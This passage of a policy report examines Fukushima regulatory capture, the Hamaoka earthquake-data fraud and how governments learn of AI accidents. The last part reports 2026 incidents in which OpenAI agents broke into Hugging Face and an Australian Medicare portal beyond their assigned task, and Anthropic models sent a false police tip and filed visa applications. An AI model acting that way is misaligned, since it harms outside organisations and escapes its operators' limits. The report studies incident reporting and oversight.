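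They also disagreed about which disasters were worth considering. Beddington said it was not sensible to plan for all the reactors and ponds failing together in the worst weather. Kondo's scenario was much closer to this, because Kan had asked him for the worst case. A minister who sees only the distances at the end of two such studies may think that one set of experts is incompetent.

SAGE's advice was the easiest to use because British ministers had a specific decision to make, asked SAGE about it beforehand and got an answer. Kosako's team, by contrast, answered dozens of questions that the agencies had not asked. The Japanese government could have asked for advice on a specific decision too, and sooner than Britain did. Kondo's study took three days, so if Kan had requested it on the first evening, he could have had at least a rough version before he had to decide whether TEPCO's workers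 could leave.

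## Regulatory capture: the Diet commission's finding, its critics and the reforms

Kan could have asked for advice earlier and more precisely, but the Diet commission doubted that NISA was able to give it. The commission thought the agency had spent years letting the power companies decide how strictly it would regulate them. If so, the causes of the bad advice in March 2011 existed long before the earthquake.

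### How a regulator comes to serve an industry

A captured regulator serves its industry instead of the public. This can happen without bribery, and the officials may believe they are doing their jobs.

Regulatory capture often starts because a company knows its own plant better than any inspector does. A regulator with few specialists has to ask the company what could go wrong and what it would cost to prevent. Officials moved between NISA and the rest of METI, so they had little time to learn about reactors. They also had a reason not to annoy METI, which wanted more nuclear power and would soon be employing them again. The power companies lobbied together through the Federation of Electric Power Companies, so an official who proposed an expensive rule faced the whole industry.

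The National Diet of Japan report used the term "regulatory capture" loosely, for a situation in which oversight "effectively ceases". That can happen because officials side with the companies or because they don't understand the plants well enough to disagree. The Diet commission wrote that a lack of expertise had resulted in capture, so people who blame incompetence or thin staffing, as the independent commission partly did, disagree with it less than they seem to.

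### What TEPCO and NISA knew about tsunamis

In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission revised its earthquake guidelines, and NISA told operators to check their existing plants, including their tsunami safety, against them. From that year, NISA and TEPCO knew that a wave reaching the ground level of Fukushima Daiichi could cut off all its electricity, and that a smaller one could disable the seawater pumps that carried heat away. NISA gave TEPCO no specific instructions to fix this. It published nothing about its discussions with the company and kept no records of them, so outsiders could not question the lack of instructions.

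TEPCO estimated the height of the wave with a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. The Diet commission found that power companies had played an improper part in drawing up the method, and that NISA had accepted it as a standard without checking whether it was valid.

*TEPCO and its governance*, Okuyama's chapter in the ten-year review that Suzuki chaired, gives a fuller account of what happened inside TEPCO. It draws on testimony and documents that became public only with the criminal trial of TEPCO's former executives, from 2017.

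In July 2002 a government earthquake research body warned that a magnitude 8 earthquake of the kind that causes large tsunamis could happen anywhere along the trench off Japan's northeast coast. TEPCO's earlier estimates had assumed that no such earthquake would happen off Fukushima. In late 2007 the company's tsunami specialists decided to follow the warning, and in the spring of 2008 a contractor calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. The ground at Units 1 to 4 was 10 metres above the sea.

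The specialists began planning a seawall and a breakwater. Masao Yoshida, the head of their department and future site superintendent, did not favour building for such a wave. On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, then second in command of the nuclear division, decided that the company would ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the question and would not change the plant's design height until the study was finished. Makoto Takao, who managed the specialists, testified that he "lost heart". Yoshida's deputy later admitted to prosecutors that there had been no particular scientific grounds for overruling them.

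The group tried again a year later, proposing a team from several departments. Muto had put off deciding the water level, and another manager asked whether they could really expect busy manufacturers to work on the problem before it was settled.

TEPCO's engineers had also estimated how likely such a wave was. By the end of 2010 some of them may have known that a wave above 10 metres would come slightly less than once in 10,000 years. Some also knew that water one metre above the ground would almost certainly wreck the power supply, and with it the core and the containment. The yearly risk was therefore roughly

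chance of a wave above 10 m × chance that it wrecks the core and containment = 1/10,000 × 1

or about 0.4% over 40 years of operation. The regulator's goal for containment failure was about one in 100,000 a year. TEPCO's published estimates for Units 1 to 4 were between 1 and 1.5 in 100 million, because they left out earthquakes and tsunamis altogether.

The company could have lowered the second number without building a seawall. Okuyama thinks that watertight doors, a spare power source on higher ground and people trained to use it could have cut that number to a tenth or a hundredth. Another operator, the Japan Atomic Power Company, finished waterproofing work at its Tokai Daini plant in September 2009 for 33 million yen, a tiny sum for a nuclear plant.

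The 2008 decision is weaker evidence of capture than it looks, because TEPCO's managers and engineers argued about the wall among themselves and no regulator took part. The decision mainly shows bad management, though the managers would have found it harder to delay an answer if they had expected NISA to insist on one.

In the week before the earthquake, a different ministry acted in a way that looks more like capture. The earthquake research body was preparing a new edition of its warning, in which it would state that huge tsunamis had repeatedly hit the coast as far south as central Fukushima. On 3 March 2011 science ministry officials showed the draft to power companies at a private meeting, and TEPCO asked them to change the wording. The draft of 8 March had a new passage stating that there was too little data to tell whether earthquakes like the one of 869 had recurred. TEPCO maintains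 that it only wanted the statement to be accurate. The new passage may well have been accurate, but a company with so much at stake should have made its case in public.

### Blackouts, earthquake checks and an American order

The commission's best evidence concerns station blackout. It found that NISA had told the operators they need not consider one, because it was unlikely and other measures were in place. NISA then asked the operators to write a report explaining why considering it was unnecessary. It's hard to think of an innocent reason for asking companies to justify their own exemption, though the National Diet of Japan summary doesn't date the exchange or name the officials. The commission had to use its legal powers to get this evidence from NISA.

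Measures against severe accidents were voluntary. In 1991 a panel of the Nuclear Safety Commission said that operators should design their own and that the authorities should not regulate the details. The operators planned for human error and other failures inside the plant, but not for earthquakes or tsunamis. Some of the emergency equipment was less robust than the equipment it was supposed to replace. When regulators began moving towards binding rules in 2010, the federation lobbied hard to slow them down, because the companies feared lawsuits and having to modify running reactors.

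The earthquake checks were also far behind. TEPCO had designed the oldest reactors to withstand ground acceleration of 265 gal (a gal is one centimetre per second squared), but its checks under the 2006 guidelines assumed 600 gal. The final reports were due in June 2009. TEPCO sent interim reports, and NISA accepted the first although it covered only the reactor building and seven of the many important safety installations. TEPCO then moved the deadline to January 2016 on its own. It knew the plant needed many reinforcements, but by March 2011 it had added none to Units 1 to 3.

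Stronger pipes might not have changed the outcome. The commission suspected that the earthquake had caused a small leak in Unit 1 but could not enter the unit to check, and the government committee blamed the tsunami for the loss of emergency power. The delay probably did more harm by holding up the tsunami review, which was part of the same exercise. As long as NISA did not enforce the deadline, Muto had time for another study.

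After the attacks of September 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered plants, in a section known as B.5.b, to prepare ways of cooling their fuel after a fire or explosion had destroyed a large part of the site. Such preparations would have been useful to Yoshida's staff, who were taking batteries out of cars and looking for someone who could operate a fire engine. NISA knew about the order but did not pass it on to TEPCO. The Diet commission said only that passing it on might have helped prevent the accident.

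### Capture, incompetence or too few people

One way to separate these explanations is to ask whether NISA knew about the dangers it failed to address. If it did, that would point to capture rather than a lack of expertise.

By this test, the earthquake checks suggest capture, because NISA needed no expertise in seismology to notice that a deadline had passed, and it knew the plant needed reinforcing. The blackout report also suggests capture. However, lack of staff might explain why NISA never examined the civil engineers' tsunami method, since few of its officials could have done so.

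Regulatory capture does not explain well why Japan failed to adopt the American B.5.b measures. The industry had not lobbied against them, and TEPCO later complained that nobody had told it about them. The commission itself listed the failure as an example of the regulators' negative attitude to foreign advances. Carelessness or insularity would explain it at least as well as capture.

The 2010 lobbying also counts slightly against the strongest version of the finding. If NISA had completely given up overseeing the industry, the federation would not have needed to campaign against its plans. A fairer description is that the regulators sometimes wanted stricter rules but usually gave way.

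### From capture to bad advice

Even if NISA was captured, that alone doesn't explain why Terasaka could not tell Kan where the generators were. Some of the steps that would link capture to his inability to answer have much better evidence than others.

The best-supported link is a lack of preparation. Because NISA never required operators to plan for a long blackout, TEPCO had no procedure for losing all power at once and little equipment for coping with it. The experts in Tokyo then had to advise on an accident that nobody had rehearsed, because the government had left severe accidents and combined disasters out of the annual drills.

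Evacuation planning offers a second well-documented link. The Nuclear Safety Commission began revising its disaster guidelines in 2006 to match new international standards. It worried that residents who had been told for years that nuclear power was safe would ask why they suddenly needed more protection, and that their doubts would spread to a project then under way to burn recycled plutonium in ordinary reactors. The revision was still unfinished in March 2011, when ministers had no plan for evacuating people beyond 10 km. Here the Diet commission found a motive as well as a failure, though at the Nuclear Safety Commission, an advisory body, rather than at NISA.

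Madarame's wrong answer to Kan about hydrogen is another plausible link, since it matched what the power companies and NISA had long assumed. But outside experts could share an industry's mistakes without being under its influence, especially when they had all learned from the same textbooks.

The weakest step in the commission's argument is its claim that capture left NISA without anyone who could explain a reactor, for which it gives little evidence. Within two days, METI found Masaya Yasui, who could do the job, in its energy conservation department. He had spent the previous months working for METI, the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Kan's immediate problem was that the ministry had sent him the wrong people. Independent regulators could also be wrong, as Jaczko was about the Unit 4 pool.

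In several of the worst moments, the company gave way to the government, which is the opposite of capture. One was Takekuro's attempt to stop the seawater injection. At Unit 2, engineers at head office agreed with the plant that venting should come first. But according to Okuyama, TEPCO's president cut into the discussion at 16:22 on 14 March and told Yoshida to follow "Chairman Madarame's method" and lower the reactor's pressure first. TEPCO also recorded that it had not told the public about rising pressure in Unit 3 that morning because NISA had banned the announcement.

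The commission answers that TEPCO weakened the rules in ordinary times and left responsibility to the government, so it had no habit of deciding for itself in an emergency. This may be true, but the main evidence that TEPCO lacked the habit is the behaviour this is supposed to explain.

In Okuyama's simpler account, TEPCO's senior managers overruled better-informed engineers in 2008 and again during the accident. Shimizu had studied economics and never specialised in nuclear engineering. But his order at Unit 2 was probably right, since the vent never worked.

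### The "Made in Japan" argument

In his preface to the English summary, Kurokawa used Japanese culture to explain the accident, calling it a disaster "Made in Japan" and naming groupism among its causes. He wanted "a global audience" to understand the mindset behind the negligence.

The main objection to this argument is that it excuses individuals. If any other Japanese manager would have done the same, nobody in particular is to blame for postponing the seawall. The argument is also of little use to a government, which can replace a regulator or rewrite a law but can't do much about groupism.

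Some of Okuyama's evidence does support Kurokawa. Toshiaki Sakai, who was senior to Takao in the tsunami group, encouraged his staff to take up smoking so that they could talk to their superiors in the smoking room. He warned one staff member to win over most other departments before a meeting, because otherwise they would complain that nobody had told them, and "that's how things end up in Japan".

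But the engineers who recommended stronger defences, the managers who waterproofed Tokai Daini and the superintendent who kept the seawater flowing were Japanese too. Okuyama draws a comparison with the United States, where engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's rockets warned on the eve of the 1986 *Challenger* launch that the cold might affect the rubber seals, and their managers overruled them. If the same thing happens in a country with a reputation for speaking up, national character is probably not the main cause.

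A milder form of the same objection applies to the commission's formal conclusion, which blamed organisations and rules. Officials at a captured regulator still make decisions, and someone at NISA must have chosen not to press TEPCO about its missed deadline.

### What the courts decided

TEPCO admitted in October 2012 that the disaster could have been prevented. Yet in legal filings from 2017 and 2019, which Okuyama quotes, the company still argued that its tsunami precautions had been appropriate and its actions reasonable. It had reason to be careful about admitting fault, because courts were then deciding whether its former executives should pay damages or go to prison.

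Muto, Takekuro and Tepco's former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, stood trial for professional negligence resulting in death and injury. The Tokyo District Court acquitted them in September 2019, and an appeal court upheld the acquittals. The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs* noted that the appeal ruling was at odds with a civil judgment against the same men. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro on 5 March 2025, according to *News Watch*, published by the anti-nuclear group CNIC. Katsumata had died the previous October.

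The civil case began in 2012, when more than 40 TEPCO shareholders demanded that former executives compensate the company. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered those three and Shimizu to pay about 13 trillion yen, finding that they could have prevented the disaster with due care. The Tokyo High Court overturned the award on 6 June 2025. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) reports that the case depended on the 2002 earthquake warning. The High Court held that the executives "cannot be found to have had this foreseeability" before the earthquake (quoted in Taipei Times, 2025).

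IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster* quotes Hiroyuki Kawai, a lawyer for the shareholders, calling the judgment "logically flawed". He argued that nobody can predict earthquakes or tsunamis precisely even now, so by this standard no executive could ever be liable for neglecting them. His side planned to appeal to the Supreme Court. The judges may have seen this problem themselves. USALI's *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, a critical legal commentary, reports that they said courts should consider holding current directors liable if a similar accident happened again.

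People who had lived near the plant sued both TEPCO and the state. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the government was not liable, according to The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026). It reasoned that the 2011 wave was so much larger than predicted that defences built for the prediction would probably have failed anyway. On 22 January 2026 the court dismissed appeals in nine more group lawsuits, according to *The State of Fukushima’s Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*. That left in place High Court rulings that TEPCO, but not the state, had to pay. The Sendai High Court ruled on another case on 16 October 2026, while residents of Tsushima, the district where many of Namie's evacuees had sheltered, were outside the court. It also ordered TEPCO to pay, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026).

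These rulings are limited evidence about regulatory capture. Under Japan's nuclear compensation law, an operator must pay for damage whether or not it was at fault, so the orders against TEPCO don't show that it was negligent. Criminal convictions require strong proof that particular people could have foreseen a particular disaster, so the acquittals don't show that TEPCO was careful. The Supreme Court cleared the state mainly because stricter regulation might not have prevented the accident, and that reasoning doesn't explain why NISA did not regulate more strictly.

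The judges and the Diet commission also used "foreseeable" in different ways. The courts asked whether the executives had strong enough evidence of a huge tsunami to give them a legal duty to act. An engineer would ask whether a one in 10,000 chance each year justified installing some watertight doors. It did, and that is easier to establish than a legal duty.

The courts also disagreed about what cheap measures could have done. The Maebashi District Court, which awarded partial compensation to evacuees in March 2017, found that raising the air intakes of the generator building would have kept the cooling working, as would putting switchgear and air-cooled generators on higher ground. The Supreme Court's reasoning about a wave larger than predicted is more persuasive for a seawall than for equipment on higher ground.

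### The Nuclear Regulation Authority

The Diet abolished NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission in 2012 and replaced them with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which opened that September. The prime minister appoints the five commissioners who run it, with the Diet's consent. The authority is attached to the environment ministry, so METI, which promotes nuclear power, no longer oversees the regulator. The authority also combines the regulator and the expert advisers, so a prime minister can go to one body for advice.

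The Diet commission had wanted a strict "no-return rule", under which officials who joined the regulator could never go back to a ministry that promotes nuclear power. The law adopted the rule but allowed exceptions for the first five years, because the authority had to hire most of its first staff from NISA. Few other people in Japan knew how to regulate a reactor. The rule gives officials less reason to please METI, but it doesn't improve their technical knowledge.

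The reform also limited the prime minister's powers, and lawmakers plainly had Kan in mind. As head of the emergency headquarters, the prime minister can still give instructions, but these may not cover the authority's technical and specialist judgements about the safety of a plant.

The limit would have made less difference in 2011 than they may have hoped, because Kan's group rarely gave formal orders about the reactors. Madarame gave the technical advice on Unit 2, and a chairman of the new authority could give the same advice with more weight. TEPCO's reform deals with the problem more directly. Under its March 2013 plan, the site commander has final responsibility for the response, and everyone else, however senior, must support him. Okuyama reports that the company now uses this arrangement in its drills.

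The limit also makes the quality of the authority's advice more important, because a prime minister who can't overrule the authority on technical matters depends heavily on it to speak clearly and early. Madarame and Terasaka failed to do this. No law can require clear and early advice, and the new arrangements have not yet faced a comparable accident.

The ten-year review was pessimistic about how much Japan had learned. In the foreword to Suzuki's report, Funabashi wrote that the government's handling of COVID-19 had exposed the same weaknesses in command and communication, even though a different party was in power. Suzuki described a "normal pattern" in which people take an inquiry's recommendations seriously while the shock lasts and then drift back to old habits. Okuyama called TEPCO's reform "still only midway". He was most troubled that neither TEPCO nor the science ministry saw anything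 wrong with their private meeting of March 2011.

### The earthquake data at Hamaoka

The best recent test of the new regulator is the Hamaoka nuclear plant, about 200 km southwest of Tokyo. The plant lies where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. In 2003 one of them, Katsuhiko Ishibashi, who later sat on the Diet commission, called Hamaoka the most dangerous nuclear power station in Japan. After the Fukushima accident, the plant's owner, Chubu Electric Power, shut down all of its reactors at the government's request.

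To restart two reactors, Chubu had to calculate the strongest shaking the site could experience. It told the authority that it had simulated 20 earthquake waves under different conditions and used the one closest to their average. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that outside lawyers found employees had instead picked the wave they wanted, then chosen 19 others that made it look average.

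Suppose a large set of simulations gave peaks that ranged from 800 to 1,600 gal and averaged 1,200 (the numbers are invented). An employee who wanted a result of 1,000 gal could pick a wave with that peak and add 19 others whose peaks averaged 1,000. A reviewer who saw only those 20 waves could check the arithmetic and find no error.

The dates below come from Xinhua, The Independent's *Japan’s ‘most dangerous’ nuclear power plant admits to manipulating earthquake safety data* and The Straits Times' *Japan’s nuclear watchdog starts probe of plant operator’s HQ over data fraud*.

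| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 to 2015 | Chubu applies to restart Units 3 and 4 |
| By 2018 | Employees are selecting waves in ways they have not disclosed |
| September 2023 | The authority approves the earthquake figure |
| February 2025 | A whistleblower contacts the authority |
| December 2025 | Chubu admits the misconduct to the authority |
| 5 January 2026 | Chubu announces it publicly |
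| 26 January 2026 | The authority begins inspecting Chubu's headquarters |
| 14 September 2026 | The lawyers' report appears; Chubu withdraws its application |

Once it had the facts, the authority behaved very differently from NISA, which had accepted a thin interim report from TEPCO and let the company delay the final one by more than six years. The authority's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, called the data "a fabrication" two days after Chubu's announcement, according to *Japan NRA Blasts Chubu Electric over N-Plant Data Fraud*. The Japan News' *Japan’s Hamaoka Nuclear Plant May See New Screenings amid Data Fraud Scandal* (2026) reported that he said the current reviews would be scrapped. A week later the commissioners were openly discussing whether to revoke the plant's permit.

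The lawyers found false explanations, concealment or other improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. Staff had felt pressure from senior management to manipulate the data, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026) reported that Chubu's president and chairperson had resigned. The company submitted an improvement plan in November (*Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal*, 2026).

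The authority's secretariat then put the case in the most serious of its four categories, according to *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别* (张, 2026), a Xinhua report that relies on unnamed sources in the Japanese media. A penalty was due by the end of the year.

The authority still missed the fraud for years. It examined the earthquake data in detail, approved the result, and learned of the fraud only from a whistleblower. Its secretariat then interviewed the whistleblower and met Chubu repeatedly, but the company took another ten months to confess. The commissioners were independent of METI and evidently willing to punish an operator, yet they depended on Chubu for data as much as NISA had depended on TEPCO.

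The authority could reduce this dependence by demanding every simulation a company has run, including the discarded ones, and repeating a sample with its own staff. That would be expensive, and a determined company could still hide some runs, but its employees would have to falsify much more.

Courts are meanwhile giving the authority's reviews more weight. In March 2026 a district court refused to stop Hokuriku Electric from restarting reactors at its Shika plant. Shareholders had argued that the directors were ignoring the risk of an accident, but the presiding judge said that directors would not normally breach their duty by restarting after experts had examined safety, according to Japan Today's *Court rejects shareholders' bid to halt planned restart of Shika reactors*. This is reasonable if the experts have honest data, but two months earlier Chubu had admitted that the experts at Hamaoka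 might not have had honest data for years.

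## How a government would learn of an accident at an AI developer

Japan's nuclear regulator learned of the false earthquake data at Hamaoka from a whistleblower. A government could learn of an accident at an AI developer from a whistleblower too, or from the company, the victim or the government's own security agencies. The best evidence so far comes from two accidents in mid-2026 at OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. In both, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) went beyond the work OpenAI had given them and got into another organisation's systems without permission.

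One victim was Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. The other was Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, but Services Australia was unaware until OpenAI told it nearly 12 weeks later.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running an internal test of its models' hacking skills when the attack happened. The dates below come from Common Dreams and two August 2026 reports: OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

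| Date, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 to 13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has broken into its systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, publish reports |

For four days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI did not know that the agents were its own. If a minister had telephoned the big AI developers on 17 July to ask whose agents they were, OpenAI might have honestly denied that they were its own. It would have been better to call Hugging Face, which had the traces of the attack on its servers.

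OpenAI told the public within about a day of learning of the attack, but it called its findings preliminary, and the fuller reports came five weeks later. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. A government would want to know on the first day how many agents were involved, since that affects how hard they are to stop. The outside investigations were voluntary, and their narrow scope left important questions open, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI.

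Experts also disagreed about what kind of event it was. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the phrase "loss of human control" because OpenAI had given the models both the task and the access. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute said, "The AI itself was the attacker." Both are probably right, since OpenAI set the task but did not choose the target. The label matters because some reporting laws apply only when a developer loses control of a model.

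### The Medicare portal

In November the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the Medicare breach. They show, almost hour by hour, how the news moved through the government. The table is based on Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, except for the last two dates, which come from KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). Times are Australian, and it was still 18 June in San Francisco when the breach happened.

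| Date, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 04:00 to 05:00 | An agent researching medical spending gets into the Medicare statistics portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September, 02:42 | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September, 14:12 | The agency's staff see the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, rates the incident "low" impact, tells the country's digital intelligence agency and takes the portal offline |
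| 17 September | The agency briefs the advisers of its minister, Katy Gallagher |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of the breach |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |

The email came just under 83 days after the breach, though the dates are 84 days apart because the breach is dated in American time and the email in Australian time. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it. The news then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

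OpenAI found the June breach while reviewing billions of test and training runs. It had started this review after the Hugging Face attack, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The June breach therefore came to light partly because Hugging Face had noticed a separate one in July.

The 29 days are harder to excuse than the 54. By 12 August OpenAI had a record of the incident, and it could have called the Australian government while it was still checking the details. Instead it eventually sent an email about a "security vulnerability" to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The email did explain that an OpenAI model had found the flaw and read some internal files, and it offered a briefing.

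Services Australia checked that inbox once a day and handled the email like any other report of a software flaw. Staff confirmed the flaw, looked for damage and took the portal offline. The "low" rating was reasonable for a software flaw, because they had found no sign that the agent had accessed anyone's personal records. But ministers could not learn from the rating how OpenAI's models were behaving, which was the more worrying part of the news.

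This also helps explain why the AI Safety Institute heard about the breach so late. On 19 September one of Gallagher's staff asked the agency's security chief, Garrett McDonald, whether he had involved the institute. He had not, because he was treating the breach as a cyber incident. The staffer suggested informing the institute soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

By then the minister's office was also worried about publicity. OpenAI had just disclosed six other incidents and promised to publish new ones within six or 12 business days. McDonald wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to announce the Medicare breach without the government's consent. That might have given officials time to check the facts, but it would also have let them decide when the public found out.

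Gallagher said the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until the briefing on 22 September, 12 days after the email. Its security staff were checking OpenAI's account against their own logs. They could see from the logs what the agent did on the portal, but not what OpenAI had asked it to do or where else it had been.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was also slow to discover what its agents had done. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one of its models sending a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. Another of its models submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, one in May and 19 in August. The company told the department on 8 October.

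### What the law requires developers to report

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful models to report certain accidents. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's *AI Act* (2024) has required reports since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce this part of the law a year later.

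| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model; catastrophic harm; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe | Close to California's | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights |
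| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable police or public safety agency | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Powers | The office can review reports and pass them on; the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | The office can make rules; the attorney general can seek up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The Commission can demand documents and access to a model, order changes or a withdrawal, and fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

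The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". A first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

California's reporting threshold is the hardest to meet. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and caused far less than the billion dollars of damage that the law treats as catastrophic. The only other clause that could have applied covers deception, but it excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it and requires evidence of a materially higher risk of catastrophe. According to GovAI, California officials said the attack fell below the threshold. The Medicare breach almost certainly would have too. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging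 Face attack, but EU law does not require an independent investigation afterwards.

A shorter deadline would shorten only part of the delay, because these deadlines start when a developer learns of an incident. If Australia had had a 72-hour rule, and OpenAI had discovered the Medicare breach on 12 August, the government would have heard by 15 August instead of 10 September. That would have been 26 days sooner, but still eight weeks after the breach.

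California has two other ways to learn of an accident. Members of the public can report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services, so a victim does not have to wait for the developer to report it. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. Both depend on someone noticing the problem.

GovAI wants governments to extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also wants rules on what data developers must keep and better ways to trace an agent to its owner. Better tracing could have shortened the four days in July when Hugging Face's attacker remained unidentified.

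Lawmakers are still changing the rules. On 18 November, California published proposals for further legislation, including ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). Australia has accepted all 18 recommendations of the review that followed the Medicare breach. It plans a new AI safety regulator and will consider requiring developers to report incidents within a fixed time (UA.News, *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*).

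### What the White House has asked for

The US has no equivalent federal law. On 9 October 2026, the day after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers had to disclose incidents and fix the harm. Its statement described reporting as a national security obligation but named no penalty, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

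Eight days later, the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, still described mandatory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). A developer reading both statements could reasonably conclude that it faced strong political pressure to report but no new legal duty.

The task force assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, to design a notification system meant to let developers tell federal officials about breaches, hacks and other incidents. It also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The task force has 120 days to make its recommendations, so they are due in the first half of February 2027.

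On 16 October three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for developers that train or test AI agents. The agencies were the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks; the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence; and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards. The National Law Review summarises what they ask a developer to report after an accident:

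- It should notify every organisation whose systems its agents compromised, including any that were not the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their security staff.
- It should make whatever reports the law already requires, such as those to CISA or the police.
- It should then voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA what the agents did without instructions, and why.

The practices also advise developers to use independent external auditors, both in preparing for incidents and in examining the evidence afterwards.

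The most useful part is the definition of a "control incident". One occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that undermine the limits its operator has set, even if no one outside the company is harmed. The agencies also want to hear about "near-misses", which are events that nearly became control incidents. Under these definitions, Services Australia could have rated the damage to its portal as low and still told ministers that a serious control incident had occurred.

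Companies may hesitate to write such reports because prosecutors or people suing them could use the contents. The task force took up liability on 12 November, but press accounts differ on whom it wanted to protect. Shorouk News, relaying Bloomberg, reported that the task force urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious incidents. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* described relief for companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed. That relief would encourage a victim like Hugging Face to speak up but would give little protection to a developer in OpenAI's position.

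The newest commitments come from the companies that signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September. On 3 December the White House said they had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

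### Who could advise within hours

A president or prime minister who hears of an AI accident will want to know within hours which model is involved, what it is doing and whether the company has stopped it. Most people who could help would need the developer's cooperation to find out.

| Possible adviser | Access without the developer's consent |
|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | They work for the developer, so a government needs its cooperation or a legal order to use them |
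| Independent evaluators | None |
| NIST's AI testing centre (US) | None |
| NSA (US) | Its own intelligence, but no general right to a developer's models or logs |
| CISA (US) | Incident reports from federal agencies, but not the developer's systems |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | None |
| National Cyber Security Centre (UK) | Its own intelligence and whatever victims share |
| AI Office (EU) | A legal right to demand documents and access to a model |

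The developer's engineers are the obvious people to call, because only they can both read the agents' logs and shut the agents down. But they may know less than a minister expects, as OpenAI's did between 13 and 20 July, and the company's lawyers will probably want to approve what the engineers say.

Independent evaluators such as METR know how to reconstruct what an agent did and have less reason to protect the developer, but they see only what the developer agrees to show them. METR's report on Hugging Face came out more than five weeks after OpenAI had identified its agents, so an evaluator starting from nothing is unlikely to help on the first day. The auditors that developers are now hiring could be quicker if they already have access when an accident happens, although the developers will have chosen them.

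#### The United States

An American president would probably call Clayton first. He leads the task force and is director of national intelligence, and in November he was also filling in as national cyber director after Trump removed Sean Cairncross, according to Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026). Having one person in three posts makes it clear whom to call, but Clayton would have to get the technical answers from others.

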